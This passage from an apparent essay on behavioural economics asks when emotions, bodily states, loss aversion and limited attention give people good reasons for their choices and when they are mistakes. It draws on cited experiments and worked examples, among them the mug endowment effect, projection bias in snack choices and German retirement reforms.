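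The disgusted students knew what had disgusted them, and most of those who read the warning found it believable. Yet 90 percent of the people who had seen the toilet film said that it could not have influenced their own preferences. Someone can know where a feeling came from without noticing that it is affecting her choice. This is especially likely if, as Lerner and colleagues think, disgust works by giving people an urge to get rid of things rather than by seeming to give them information about the box. So if an influence remains after the attribution test, the person may endorse it, or she may be unable to detect it.

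The test also depends on what she believes about the source of her feeling, and that belief may be false. Schwarz and Clore had invented the story about the room. The students' sadness came from a real event they had experienced, which had at least some bearing on how satisfied they should be with their lives, but they discounted it because they believed the story. Similarly, if a bride believes friends who blame her dread on wedding nerves, the dread may stop influencing her even if it was a response to the man she is about to marry.

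### Whether the emotion fits

Philosophers of emotion ask instead whether an emotion fits its object. Fear fits something dangerous, disgust fits something contaminated, and grief fits the loss of something valuable. Intensity matters too, because terror does not fit a small danger. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish fit from whether an emotion is useful or morally right. Amusement fits a funny joke, for instance, even if the joke is cruel and it would be wrong to laugh.

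The two approaches give the same verdict on the highlighters, because the toilet caused the disgust, and disgust fits the toilet but not a set of pens. They give different verdicts on a walker who is terrified of a grass snake that she knows is harmless. Her fear is integral, since the snake causes it, and telling her so will not make it fade. But the fear does not fit, because the snake is no danger to her. She may still be wise to take another path, like the gambler who avoids a regret she thinks foolish, because walking past the snake would frighten her. Her fear is not evidence that walking past it would be dangerous.

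An emotion can also fit by luck. Suppose a passenger about to board a small boat is anxious because she has drunk too much coffee, and she mistakes her anxiety for fear of the crossing. The boat has no life jackets and the sea is rough, so her fear fits. If she would have felt the same on a safe boat, her fear gave her no evidence of danger. But she still has good reason to stay ashore, and it would be bad advice to tell her to dismiss the feeling as caffeine and go. The coffee may even have helped, if it made her nervous enough to look for the life jackets.

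Neither approach helps much when a man is miserable because his football team lost and he is invited to a party that evening. His mood is incidental, because the match caused it, and sadness does not fit the party, which may be excellent. Yet if he would stand in a corner all evening thinking about the match, he has a good reason to stay at home. Learning where his mood came from should not change his decision, because he is not using the mood as evidence about the party. His mood makes the party worse for him, just as hunger, arousal and pain can change the value of an option. If the party is next month, when he will have forgotten the match, his mood only makes it seem worse, and he should ignore it.

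The sad buyers may have had a good reason to pay more for highlighters. Lerner and colleagues mention evidence that shopping lifts the mood of compulsive shoppers who feel depressed. If a small new possession cheers up a sad person, it is worth more to her than to someone in a neutral mood, and paying more for it is no mistake. However, the experiment did not measure whether the highlighters cheered anyone up.

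Grief can be relevant to a choice that did not cause it. Harvard Magazine's *The Financial Cost of Feeling* describes the traditional economic view that grief over a death in the family should not affect what someone spends on shoes. That is mostly right for shoes. But when a widow is deciding whether to take the holiday she had planned with her husband, her grief is a fitting response to a loss that has changed what the holiday is worth to her, because part of its value was his company. An experimenter who asked only whether the holiday had caused her sadness would wrongly class it as irrelevant to the decision, or "incidental".

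Depression is even harder to judge, because it may not be about anything in particular or come from any single event. A depressed man who turns down dinner with friends may be right that he would not enjoy it, if his illness stops him from enjoying company. He may also believe that his friends don't want him there and that he will never enjoy company again. Depression can produce both of these beliefs without any evidence, and he may still hold them after being told that it did. An adviser who dismissed all three beliefs as symptoms could ignore a correct prediction about the evening, but accepting them all would leave the man with two that are probably false.

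## When does a change of state change what a person wants?

A change of state changes what a person wants when it changes what an option will do for her, as hunger makes a meal more satisfying. She then has a good reason to choose differently. But many choices take effect later, when she will be in another state, and people tend to judge those choices partly by how they feel now. A man whose football team has just lost makes this mistake if his misery leads him to turn down an invitation to a party next month.

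Economists write the value of an option as u(c, s), where c is what the person consumes and s is her state when she consumes it. "Consumption" here covers any experience, including an illness, and the state can be her hunger, her health, an addiction or the weather around her. Suppose a woman has these values:

| | Cold day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | 8 | 2 |
| Ice cream | 3 | 9 |

She wants soup on cold days and ice cream on hot ones, which is consistent because her values in the table stay the same and only the weather changes. Letting her wants depend on a state needs a limit, as did the fuller descriptions that made Hausman's tastes for coffee and beer consistent. Otherwise, having just read the word "die" in the disease problem could count as a state. It helps to require that s be her state when the option takes effect, because the word she read makes no difference to how many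 people are alive once the epidemic is over.

### Beliefs and values in the same choice

If a person's values depend on the state, her choices may not show what she believes. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a man whom a neurological disease has paralysed and who may or may not recover within a year. His wife values extra money more if he recovers. In a 2023 version of the paper, she is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. She would lose $10,000 if he recovered and gain $90,000 if he didn't, so her indifference means that:

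P(recovers) × 10,000 × value of a dollar if he recovers = P(paralysed) × 90,000 × value of a dollar if he is paralysed

Her choice fits three different beliefs about his chance of recovery. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she thinks the chance is 90 percent. If it is worth twice as much when he recovers, she thinks the chance is about 82 percent, and if it is worth three times as much, 75 percent.

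This is the identification problem. Expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility, so an observer can raise the probability of a state, shrink the utilities in it by the same factor, and predict the same choices. The observer can also add a constant to every utility in one state without changing any prediction. The wife's bets therefore don't show how much she wants her husband to recover.

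A change of state can change what a person wants, and an observer who overlooks this may think that a consistent person is contradicting himself. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) discusses Mr Smith, whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. If she lives, he will value x dollars at x, but if she dies, he will become more cautious and value them at √x. He thinks the two outcomes are equally likely and, to add a detail to the example, that the operation has a 10 percent chance of succeeding within an hour.

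- For a prize of $100, a bet on a quick success is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him, and a bet on failure is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. He bets on a quick success.
- For a prize of $9, the bets are worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. He bets on failure.

Mr Smith seems to have changed his mind about which event is more likely, although his beliefs have stayed the same. Leonard Savage's method of inferring beliefs from bets rules out people like him, because it assumes that a person has the same attitude to risk in every state. Baccelli points out that a rational person's attitude to risk can differ between states.

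Tsakas solves the problem by having the wife bet instead on which treatment her husband gets in a trial. He has an even chance of getting a new drug or a placebo, and nobody tells her which he got. Her first set of bets can pay out only if he recovers, and her second only if he stays paralysed. Within each set, his health is the same whichever treatment he had, so a dollar is worth the same to her and the bets reveal her beliefs.

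Suppose they show that she thinks he is two-thirds likely to have had the drug if he recovers and 40 percent likely if he doesn't. Since he had an even chance of getting the drug, she must put his overall chance of recovery at 37.5 percent. That means she gives him a 25 percent chance on the placebo, which is what she would have believed without the trial. The method assumes that she doesn't care which treatment he had, but that is easier to accept than assuming she doesn't care whether he recovers.

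The distinction between a change in what a person believes and a change in what she wants matters to anyone who advises people. A patient who refuses an operation after a diagnosis may have become too pessimistic about surgery, or she may now care more about spending the next few months at home. Her doctor should correct a false belief about the surgery, but has no such reason to correct her wish to be at home.

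### Spending and illness

Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013), in *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, estimated how illness changes the marginal utility of consumption, which is the value of spending a little more. They used a survey that followed older people over several years, and treated reported well-being as a stand-in for utility. If money does less for people when they are ill, well-being should depend less on income among people with more chronic diseases. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of diseases was associated with a 10 to 25 percent fall in marginal utility.

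If this is right, a healthy person who plans to spend less in her years of illness is not neglecting her future self. But later estimates disagree about the size of the effect and even its direction.

Leive and Sun (2025), in *Fit to consume*, followed 12,742 Singaporeans through monthly surveys. When a person's health index fell by one standard deviation, her household's everyday spending fell by about 10 percent, with sharp falls in spending on food, restaurant meals and holidays. People with more in their medical savings accounts cut back by similar amounts, which suggests that lack of money was not the cause. Leive and Sun estimate that the marginal utility of consumption is 3.5 percent higher for each standard deviation of better health, a much smaller effect than the American estimate.

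A European study, *Health and the Marginal Utility of Consumption*, concluded the opposite, that money matters more to people who have difficulty with everyday activities. It estimated how much extra income people needed after a health shock to feel as well off financially as before. Medical bills did not explain the result. Perhaps both findings are right about different conditions, since someone with heart disease may enjoy restaurants less, while someone who can't dress herself has new uses for money. An adviser who knows only that a client is ill can't tell which way the client's preferences should have moved.

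*Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) used Italian data from before an earthquake and found that people described themselves as more patient when their own incomes were higher. The study treats this as a bias in their answers, but such a bias can be hard to distinguish from a sensible response to circumstances, because someone who is short of cash this month has good reason to want money sooner.

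### Projecting today's tastes

Wanting different things in different states is no mistake, but people often predict those wants badly. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), argue that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. Their formula is:

predicted utility = (1 − a) × u(c, future state) + a × u(c, present state)

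Here a is a number between 0 and 1. Someone with an a of 0 predicts her tastes perfectly, and someone with an a of 1 expects to want tomorrow exactly what she wants now.

Suppose a shopper is considering a $4 frozen pizza for an evening when she won't be hungry. A pizza is worth $10 to her when she is hungry and $2 when she isn't. If she shops after a meal, she correctly values it at $2 and doesn't buy it. If she shops hungry and her a (the weight she gives her current state) is 0.5, she predicts a value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = $6 and buys it. She would buy it with any a above 0.25. If she were going to be hungry that evening, buying the pizza would be right.

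Loewenstein also calls such failures empathy gaps, because a calm or "cold" person finds it as hard to imagine being hungry, afraid or aroused as to imagine being somebody else. In one experiment, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who had already tried it and become curious. People in a "hot" state also misjudge what they will want when they are calmer.

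### Snacks, coats and convertibles

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested both directions with 200 people at workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose a free snack to receive a week later, from a selection of healthy snacks (apples and bananas) and unhealthy ones (crisps, nuts and chocolate bars). The researchers asked some people right after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry, and promised to deliver the snack at one of those two times. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack.

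| | Delivery late in the afternoon | Delivery after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose late in the afternoon | 78% | 42% |
| Chose after lunch | 56% | 26% |

It makes sense for a person's choice of snack to depend on when it will be delivered, because a chocolate bar does more for her if she is hungry then. The time at which she chooses shouldn't matter, since it has no effect on how hungry she will be in a week. Yet for the same delivery time, people who chose when they were hungry picked unhealthy snacks more often. If 78 percent of people really want an unhealthy snack when hungry and 26 percent do after lunch, those who chose while hungry for delivery after lunch made about 70 percent of the adjustment they should have made, and those who chose after lunch for delivery in the late afternoon made nearly 60 percent.

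The researchers came back a week later and let everyone choose again. About 70 percent of those who had picked fruit now took an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 percent of the others changed to fruit. Projection bias can't explain all of this, because many people changed even though they were about as hungry as when they first chose. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after a "last cigarette". These smokers feel the desire and know how strong it is, but they demand self-control from their future selves that they won't exercise now.

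They may still be wrong to think the promise will work. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, 100 people chose over seven weeks how much tedious transcription to do for various wages. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, and their predictions suggested they foresaw only 9 to 18 percent of this tendency. Projection bias also reduced the number of tasks people wanted to do by 4 to 12 percent.

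*Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) found a similar pattern with the weather in orders for cold-weather items such as winter clothing. If the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower, customers were 3.95 percent more likely to return the item. The effect is small, but returns are unusually good evidence of a mistake, because the customers themselves reversed the decision.

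*The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (Busse, Pope and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 40 million vehicle sales and found that whether people bought a convertible or a four-wheel drive depended heavily on the weather at the time, although most would own the car through many changes of season. An earlier version, *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, also covered four million house sales, and found that a swimming pool or central air conditioning added more to the price of a house when the buyer signed in summer. But a hot day may simply have drawn buyers' attention to the pool, rather than made them mispredict their tastes.

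Mistakes like these do not cancel out over time. Loewenstein and colleagues explain that a person with one chance to buy a convertible is as likely to miss a good purchase as to make a bad one. But if she can keep going back to the showroom and can't easily return the car, one sunny afternoon is enough to make her buy it.

Recent experiments on hunger have mostly studied choices for the present. *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice* (2025) tested 70 people twice, once hungry and once after a protein shake matched to their metabolic rate. Hunger changed what they attended to and how they weighed a food's different qualities. *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice* (2026) cites other evidence that hungry people prefer larger portions and food they can have immediately. These findings support the idea that u depends on s, but they are not evidence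 of projection bias, which appears only when people choose for a state other than their current one.

### Comparing the two states

The studies of snacks, coats and cars use the same test, comparing a person's state when she chooses with her state when she will use what she has chosen. If the choice varies with the later state, it reflects something that matters. If it varies with the present state while the later one stays the same, it is probably a mistake. Warning people about disgust was difficult because they had to notice its influence, but researchers can apply this test without asking people to notice what is influencing them or to explain themselves.

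A person's present state can sometimes be evidence about their later one. Someone who has just moved to Chicago and orders a coat on the first freezing day has learned how cold winters there feel. Such learning would not make customers more likely to return their coats, so it explains the catalogue results poorly, but it could explain some purchases of four-wheel drives.

The test also assumes that the tastes a person has in the later state are the ones that count. This is reasonable for pizza, because nobody thinks she understands better when hungry what pizza is worth on a full stomach. The assumption is less obviously reasonable when the change of state alters her view of what makes a life good.

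### When neither state has the facts wrong

Healthy people predict that they would rate life on dialysis at 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rate it at 0.56. Loewenstein and colleagues attribute much of this gap to projection bias, because healthy people underestimate how much patients adapt. Healthy people's ratings move closer to the patients' when researchers get them to think about adaptation. People waiting for a kidney transplant similarly overestimated how much it would change their own quality of life. A year later, those who had received one reported a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who hadn't reported a higher one.

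Correcting the prediction may not remove the whole disagreement. A keen traveller may accept that she would be fairly content on dialysis, but only because she would stop caring about travel, and she may not want to become that person. A patient who has changed in this way may find her old ambitions rather empty. A health service has to choose between healthy people's ratings and patients' ratings, and the choice reverses its priorities. On the healthy people's figures, preventing a year of dialysis gains 0.61 and keeping a dialysis patient alive for a year gains 0.39. On the patients' figures, the gains are 0.44 and 0.56.

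An advance directive, which states what treatment a person would want if she could no longer decide, can create a conflict between her earlier and later preferences. Suppose a retired teacher writes that doctors should not treat her for pneumonia if she has severe dementia. Years later she has both, and she spends her days happily listening to music. If she wrote the directive because she expected to be miserable, her prediction was wrong, and her doctors have some reason to set the directive aside. But she may have foreseen the contentment and still not wanted to live without her memory and independence. In that case, neither her earlier refusal nor her present enjoyment rests on a factual error.

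Ulysses also knew that his preferences would change, so he had his crew tie him to the mast to keep him from following the Sirens' song. His case is easier because the change was temporary. Once the ship had passed, he could look back on both states and be glad of the ropes. The teacher will never again be able to judge whether her directive was wise, and the fact that her present tastes came later is not in itself a reason to follow them.

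With addiction, some of the disagreement is again a mistake. A student who starts smoking during a stressful year and plans to stop when she graduates may underestimate how much she will want to continue. But once she is addicted, a cigarette really is worth more to her. If she predicts her cravings perfectly and buys enough cigarettes for the month, she has no projection bias, but whether she should smoke is still an open question. That question is about which state to be in, and her purchases in each state reveal as little about it as the wife's bets reveal about how much she wants her husband to recover.

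A smoker may think smoking is worth the risk whenever she craves a cigarette and not worth it whenever she doesn't, with the same cancer statistics in mind both times. Her calmer judgment isn't neutral, because someone who isn't craving a cigarette tends to underestimate how unpleasant it will be to go without one.

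## Is loss aversion a real preference or a mistake?

Loss aversion, which means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain, is probably partly a preference and partly a mistake. Losses do upset people, but often less than they expect, and what counts as a loss can depend on something as arbitrary as a label. Loss aversion is the usual explanation for the endowment effect, the gap between owners' and non-owners' prices seen with the highlighters. Unlike hunger, which makes a meal more satisfying, owning a thing doesn't make it more useful.

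### The price of a mug

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, give a person's utility two parts:

utility = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

The first part, m(c), is consumption utility, which is what she gets from having c. The second is gain-loss utility, which compares c with her reference point r. In its simplest form:

- μ(z) = η × z if z is a gain
- μ(z) = η × λ × z if z is a loss

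Here η is the weight of gains and losses relative to consumption, and λ is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. A loss-averse person has a λ above 1. She counts gains and losses separately for each good, so when she sells a mug, she loses a mug and gains money.

Suppose a mug gives a woman $5 worth of consumption utility, η is 1 and λ is 3. At a price of p dollars, her position is:

| Her situation | Value of the mug to her | Value of the money to her | Indifferent at |
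|---|---|---|---|
| She owns the mug and may sell it | 5 + 3 × 5 = 20 | p + p = 2p | $10 |
| She may choose the mug or the money as a gift | 5 + 5 = 10 | p + p = 2p | $5 |
| She has no mug and may buy one | 5 + 5 = 10 | p + 3p = 4p | $2.50 |

So she wouldn't sell the mug for $9 and wouldn't buy it for $3. Counting both parts of her utility, a lost dollar matters twice as much to her as a gained one, which is a typical ratio. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) found an average of 1.955 across 607 estimates.

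Her refusal to sell for $9 has three possible interpretations. She may be right that she would miss the mug that much, in which case the extra weight on losses belongs in any account of her welfare. She may instead be predicting her feelings badly, as people do when they project today's tastes onto the future. If she would have forgotten the mug by the evening, refusing cost her $4. Or the extra weight may only reflect which reference level the situation made salient. Giving up the mug counts as a loss if the experimenter has told her "this mug is yours", but not if the experimenter offers her the mug or the money as a gift.

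### Do losses hurt as much as people expect?

*Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, 2006) compared predicted with actual feelings in two experiments. In the first, 54 people took part in a card-guessing game. Some received $5 and played until they were $4 up or $4 down. The others watched a game and predicted how they would have felt. The watchers expected losing to change their happiness more than winning would. But the players who won were not significantly happier than those who lost, though there were only about 25 players in total.

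In the second experiment, 51 students received $5 and then won another $5 or lost $3 on a coin toss. Most people would refuse this bet. When the researchers offered a similar choice to 21 others, 16 were unwilling to risk $3. The students predicted that losing $3 would affect them more than winning $5, both immediately and ten minutes later. The winners felt about as happy as they had predicted, but the losers felt better than they had predicted at both times.

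The researchers also asked roughly half of the students what they expected to be thinking about after ten minutes. The losers in this group mostly expected to be disappointed, and only 42 percent expected to think about the $2 they would still have. But 75 percent actually thought about the $2, and only 29 percent mentioned disappointment.

These participants had changed their reference point. Before the toss they compared losing with having $5, and afterwards they compared it with having arrived with nothing. The experiment shows that people may soon stop seeing a loss as a loss, and don't expect to. It doesn't show that a loss is painless while they still see it as one. Kermer and colleagues accept that their gift of $5 made the change of reference point easy, and that large losses may hurt more than equal gains please. They think people would overestimate the pain even then, but a loss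 of $3 is weak evidence about losing a house.

Later evidence is mixed. If loss aversion were an accurate forecast of pain, the most loss-averse people should feel the worst after losing, but Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) report in a review that happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to the loss aversion people show when they choose. However, Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, cite studies suggesting that the pain of losing is real. People become less loss averse when they use techniques to control their emotions, and loss aversion is correlated with activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. Emotion therefore probably plays a part, but it could be dread felt while choosing, which may end as soon as the choice is made.

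### What makes something a loss

Kőszegi and Rabin propose that a person's reference point is what she recently expected to happen. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, even if $50,000 is a raise. Someone who misses a concert she expected to attend feels worse than someone who never planned to go.

Now suppose the woman arrives expecting to sell her mug for p dollars. Keeping it would mean gaining a mug, worth 10 to her, and losing p dollars, which counts as a loss of 4p, so she sells at any price above $2.50. At $9, she would follow whichever plan she arrived with, keeping or selling. Selling is the better plan, because it leaves her with $9 instead of a mug worth $5. Kőszegi and Rabin show that if nothing is uncertain, a person who picks the best plan she can stick to chooses as if she had no loss aversion at all. They also predict that the gap between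 buying and selling prices will disappear among people who expect to trade, because a merchant, for example, doesn't feel selling her stock as a loss. Kermer and colleagues likewise suggest that people could learn from repeated losses in quick succession, and cite the economist John List's 2003 study of market experience.

Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, tested the role of expectations in an experiment with 1,024 people in Bonn. Each person received one of two objects at random, such as a thermos or a picnic mat, and could swap it for the other. About half should have wanted to swap, but only 38 percent did. Other participants knew they had a 50 percent chance of having to swap regardless of their choice. If the reference point is what a person already has, this shouldn't affect anyone's choice. If it is what the person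 expects to have, someone who is loss-averse should become more willing to swap, because trying to keep the object leaves them unsure what they will end up with.

On average, the threat of a forced swap didn't change how willing people were to swap. Campos-Mercade and colleagues had already estimated each person's loss aversion from how much she favoured a different object they had given her. The threat made the more loss-averse people keener to swap and the least loss-averse people less keen, so the two reactions cancelled out. Expectations therefore seem to matter, but the researchers found patterns their model couldn't explain and think other things, such as current ownership, matter too.

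An expectation can be a good reason for feeling a loss, since people make plans around what they expect. Other reference points have much less to do with a person's life. Reck and Seibold cite Alex Rees-Jones's 2018 study of American taxpayers, which found that suspiciously many owed exactly nothing when they filed their returns. Whether someone owes money at that point depends largely on how much tax their employer has already withheld. A taxpayer who hunts for another deduction to avoid a $50 bill, but wouldn't bother to raise a refund by $50, is responding to the withholding schedule, since the $50 is worth the same to her either way.

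### How many people are loss averse

Estimates vary considerably around the average of nearly 2. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists two earlier meta-analyses with lower figures. One, of 17 studies of gambles, estimated the weight on losses at 1.31, and the other, of 33 studies of how consumers choose brands, estimated it at between 1.49 and 1.73. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate was 2.25.

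Campos-Mercade and colleagues classify about a quarter of their participants as gain-seeking, the opposite of loss averse, with a λ below 1. If the mug owner had a λ of 0.5, she would sell the mug for anything above $3.75 but pay up to $6.67 to get one. They also cite Chapman and colleagues, who found that gain-seeking people made up about 22 percent of participants in earlier studies of gambles but as much as 59 percent of the general population.

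A person's λ also doesn't seem to be a fixed trait. In a second experiment, Campos-Mercade and colleagues estimated λ for about 450 students in two ways: from how much tedious transcription they would do for certain and uncertain wages, and from their choices between gambles. The two estimates had a correlation of only 0.09. In *Reference Point Theory*, Mellers and Yin (2023) found that people are often loss averse when they feel good about their reference point and often gain-seeking when they feel bad about it. An adviser who sees a client refuse a risky investment therefore learns little about how the client would feel about moving house.

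### Welfare under both answers

Reck and Seibold don't try to settle whether loss aversion is a preference or a mistake. In the method they published in 2026, they work out what a policy does to people's welfare under each answer. If x is the amount of some good that a person chooses, y is her spending on everything else and v is her gain-loss utility, then:

- she chooses as if to maximise u(x) + y + v(x, r)
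- her welfare is u(x) + y + π × v(x, r)

The number π is a value judgment. It is 1 if her gains and losses count towards her welfare and 0 if they are only a bias. A small change in her reference point then affects her welfare as follows:

change in welfare = π × direct effect + (1 − π) × behavioural effect

The direct effect is the change in how her situation feels to her if her choices stay the same. The behavioural effect is the change in her welfare from choosing differently. When π is 1, her feelings of gain and loss count fully and she was already choosing what was best for her, so a slight change in her behaviour makes almost no difference and only the direct effect matters. When π is 0, those feelings don't count but have been distorting her choices, so a change in her behaviour can make her better or worse off.

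### Retiring at the normal age

Reck and Seibold apply this to German workers born in 1946, whose "normal retirement age" was 65. These workers were about thirty times more likely to retire in the month they turned 65 than retirements at nearby ages would predict. Money doesn't explain this, because working past 65 raised their pensions faster than working up to it had. Reck and Seibold infer that workers treat retiring later than normal as a loss of leisure. They estimate that each month of work past 65 feels as though it costs an extra 46 percent of a month's gross pay.

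They then simulated two reforms, each of which would delay retirement by 4.5 months on average. One raises the normal retirement age to 66. The other raises the pension bonus for working past 65 from 6 to 10.4 percent a year. The figures are in euros per worker, and Reck and Seibold (2025), in slides for *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, present them in this order:

| | Normal age raised to 66 | Bigger bonus |
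|---|---|---|
| Public finances | +10,000 | −1,700 |
| Workers' consumption | +600 | +12,100 |
| Burden of extra work | −3,000 | −2,200 |
| **Total if feelings of loss don't count** | **+7,600** | **+8,200** |
| Loss felt from working longer | −6,800 | −8,700 |
| Relief because the normal age is later | +7,900 | 0 |
| **Total if they count** | **+8,700** | **−500** |

Raising the normal retirement age helps people whether their loss aversion is a bias or a real part of their welfare. Loss aversion makes leisure seem more valuable, and the reform weakens this effect. If the feeling of loss is a bias, it has been making people retire too early by their own standards, and the new age moves them closer to the retirement they would otherwise want. If the feeling is a real part of their welfare, someone who works until 65 and a half is better off because she no longer feels that she has worked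 too long.

The bonus leaves the normal retirement age at 65 and pays people to work past it. If their reluctance to work longer is a bias, the payment helps counteract it. If it is a real preference, they do suffer the loss, and the state is paying them to do something whose harm to them outweighs its benefit. The best bonus is 20.4 percent a year if the reluctance is a bias and 7.8 percent if it is a real preference.

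Reck and Seibold allow π to be only 0 or 1, but losses may hurt about half as much as people expect. Since π doesn't affect what anyone chooses, the total changes linearly between those two values. When π is one half, raising the normal age gains about €8,200 and the bigger bonus gains about €3,800. The bigger bonus does harm only if more than about 94 percent of the feeling of loss counts, so the case against this increase is weaker than the two totals suggest.

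The case for raising the normal retirement age also has weaknesses. The total includes a large saving to the state, partly from a cut in pensions for people who retire before the new age. Workers lose about €2,400 on average if their feelings of loss don't count and €1,300 if they do. Without the pension cut, workers would gain and the total would stay the same.

The conclusion also depends on what kind of gain-loss utility people have. Workers might retire at 65 because they undervalue leisure beyond the normal amount, and so work longer than they should, rather than because they fear losing leisure. Both explanations could produce the same choices, but if workers undervalue extra leisure, raising the normal age would do harm whether we treat their gain-loss utility as a real preference or a mistake. Reck and Seibold set this possibility aside because the psychological evidence favours loss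 aversion.

They take more seriously the possibility that some workers stay on until 65 because retiring earlier would feel like a loss of income. They estimate that this is true of about 13 percent of those who retire at the normal age. Raising the normal retirement age to 66 would still gain €7,600 if feelings of loss don't count, but only €2,700 if they do. If the share were above 18 percent, the second figure would be negative. At 13 percent, the best normal retirement age is above 68 if loss aversion is a bias and slightly below 66 if it is a real preference.

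## Can limited attention justify choices that vary with context?

Limited attention can justify the way a person chooses, but it doesn't show that she wanted what she chose. Finding out about options takes time and effort, so a sensible person relies partly on what she expects, and her expectations vary with context. Some of her choices will be worse for her than the alternative, even though she had good reason not to look harder. The dispute over loss aversion was about whether it is a preference or a mistake, and these choices don't fit either description well.

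### Deciding how much to find out

Economists call this behaviour rational inattention. In the theory, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced, a person first decides how much to learn and what to learn about, and then takes the action that looks best. She does both so as to maximise:

expected utility − λ × information acquired

Here λ is the utility she gives up to get a unit of information. The amount of information is the expected fall in her uncertainty, which is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions she would need to ask. She can ask about anything, so she asks only questions whose answers might change what she does.

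Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, published in 2015, worked out how such a person chooses from a list of actions. Because she rarely learns everything, her choices look partly random. The chance that she takes an action is proportional to:

average chance of the action × exp(u/λ)

In this formula, u is the action's true utility that day, and the average chance is how often she takes the action across all the situations she expects to face.

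Suppose a commuter can take a bus or a train, the faster one is worth 1 more to her than the slower one, and λ is 1. If she takes the bus half the time on average, then on a day when the bus is faster she takes it with probability 0.5e / (0.5e + 0.5), or 0.73. If she takes it 80 percent of the time on average, the probability is 0.92, even though the bus and the train are worth the same to her in both cases.

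Her average chance of taking the bus depends on the cost of information and on what she expects from her surroundings, so it doesn't measure how much she likes buses. The table shows the best policy in three invented towns, assuming that she knows how often each route is faster but not which is faster today.

| How often the bus is faster | Takes the bus on average | Takes it when the bus is faster | Takes it when the train is faster |
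|---|---|---|---|
| 36% of days | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| 50% of days | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 64% of days | 80% | 92% | 60% |

In a town where the bus is faster on more than about 73 percent of days, she does best to take it every day without checking. She checks more carefully when more is at stake. In the middle town, she would take the faster route 95 percent of the time if it were worth 3 more to her than the slower one, instead of 1 more.

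A new option can also make checking worthwhile. Suppose a saver can choose between an ordinary account and a bond fund that pays more only if interest rates fall. She thinks a fall is so unlikely that she puts her money in the account without reading the news. Then her bank offers a bet that pays a large sum if rates rise and loses as much if they fall. She now has a reason to read the news, and if it persuades her that rates will fall, she buys the bond fund. Matějka and McKay prove that adding an option can raise the chance of choosing an existing one in this way. The diner learned something about the restaurant from the frog's legs themselves, but the bet only gives the saver a reason to learn about interest rates.

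### A good policy and a bad choice

In the third town, the commuter's policy gets her the faster route on 73 percent of days. After a deduction for the attention it takes, the policy is worth about 0.66 a day, compared with 0.64 for always taking the bus and 0.35 for checking until she is certain. No other policy does better, so it would be unfair to call her careless. Yet when the train is faster, she takes the bus 60 percent of the time, even though it isn't what she wants on those days.

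*When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) calls a choice improvable if someone with the same information and aims, who could work everything out perfectly, would have chosen differently. A shortcut is not a mistake if it is the best available given the effort it saves, but the choice it leads to may still be improvable. Someone else might have better tools, or might be deciding for many people at once, as when one clerk checks the timetable once for a thousand commuters.

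The commuter's context-dependence is legitimate, because living where the bus is usually faster is a good reason to lean towards the bus. Her town affects which route she expects to be faster, but what she wants is the same in all three towns. If somebody told her each morning which route was faster, she would take it wherever she lived. An economist who recorded only her bus rides on days when the train was faster might wrongly conclude that she would pay to travel by bus, and a transport planner who cut the train service as a result would also be making a mistake.

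### The same value in two ranges

Besides limited attention, the brain has a limited range of responses with which to represent how good something is. According to the principle of efficient coding, it uses most of that range for the values it usually encounters. *Resource-rational decision making* (Bhui, Lai and Gershman, 2021) reviews this work and also derives Matějka and McKay's choice formula from a penalty on complex ways of responding to the world.

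As a simple case, imagine that a person has only ten responses, from "worst" to "best".

- If she usually meets values spread evenly between 0 and 10, each response covers 1 unit. A value of 5.5 gets the sixth response and a value of 7.5 gets the eighth.
- If she usually meets values spread evenly between 0 and 40, each response covers 4 units. Now 5.5 and 7.5 both get the second response.

An option worth 7.5 therefore looks good in the first setting and poor in the second, where she can't distinguish it from an option worth 5.5. When values are unevenly spread and there are many responses, the best code ranks each value by the share of usual values below it, so common values get most of the responses. This code also minimises the chance of ranking two options wrongly, provided both come from the usual range.

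Bhui and colleagues cite experiments that fit this account. People are less sensitive to a difference between two options when both are far from the average value, or when values vary widely. People also find the same value more attractive when it is above the average than below it. The mind might do this by comparing an option with a few examples from memory and counting how many it beats. Vlaev (2018) similarly argues in *Local Choices* that people cannot represent absolute magnitudes well, so their choices are often consistent within a context but not between contexts.

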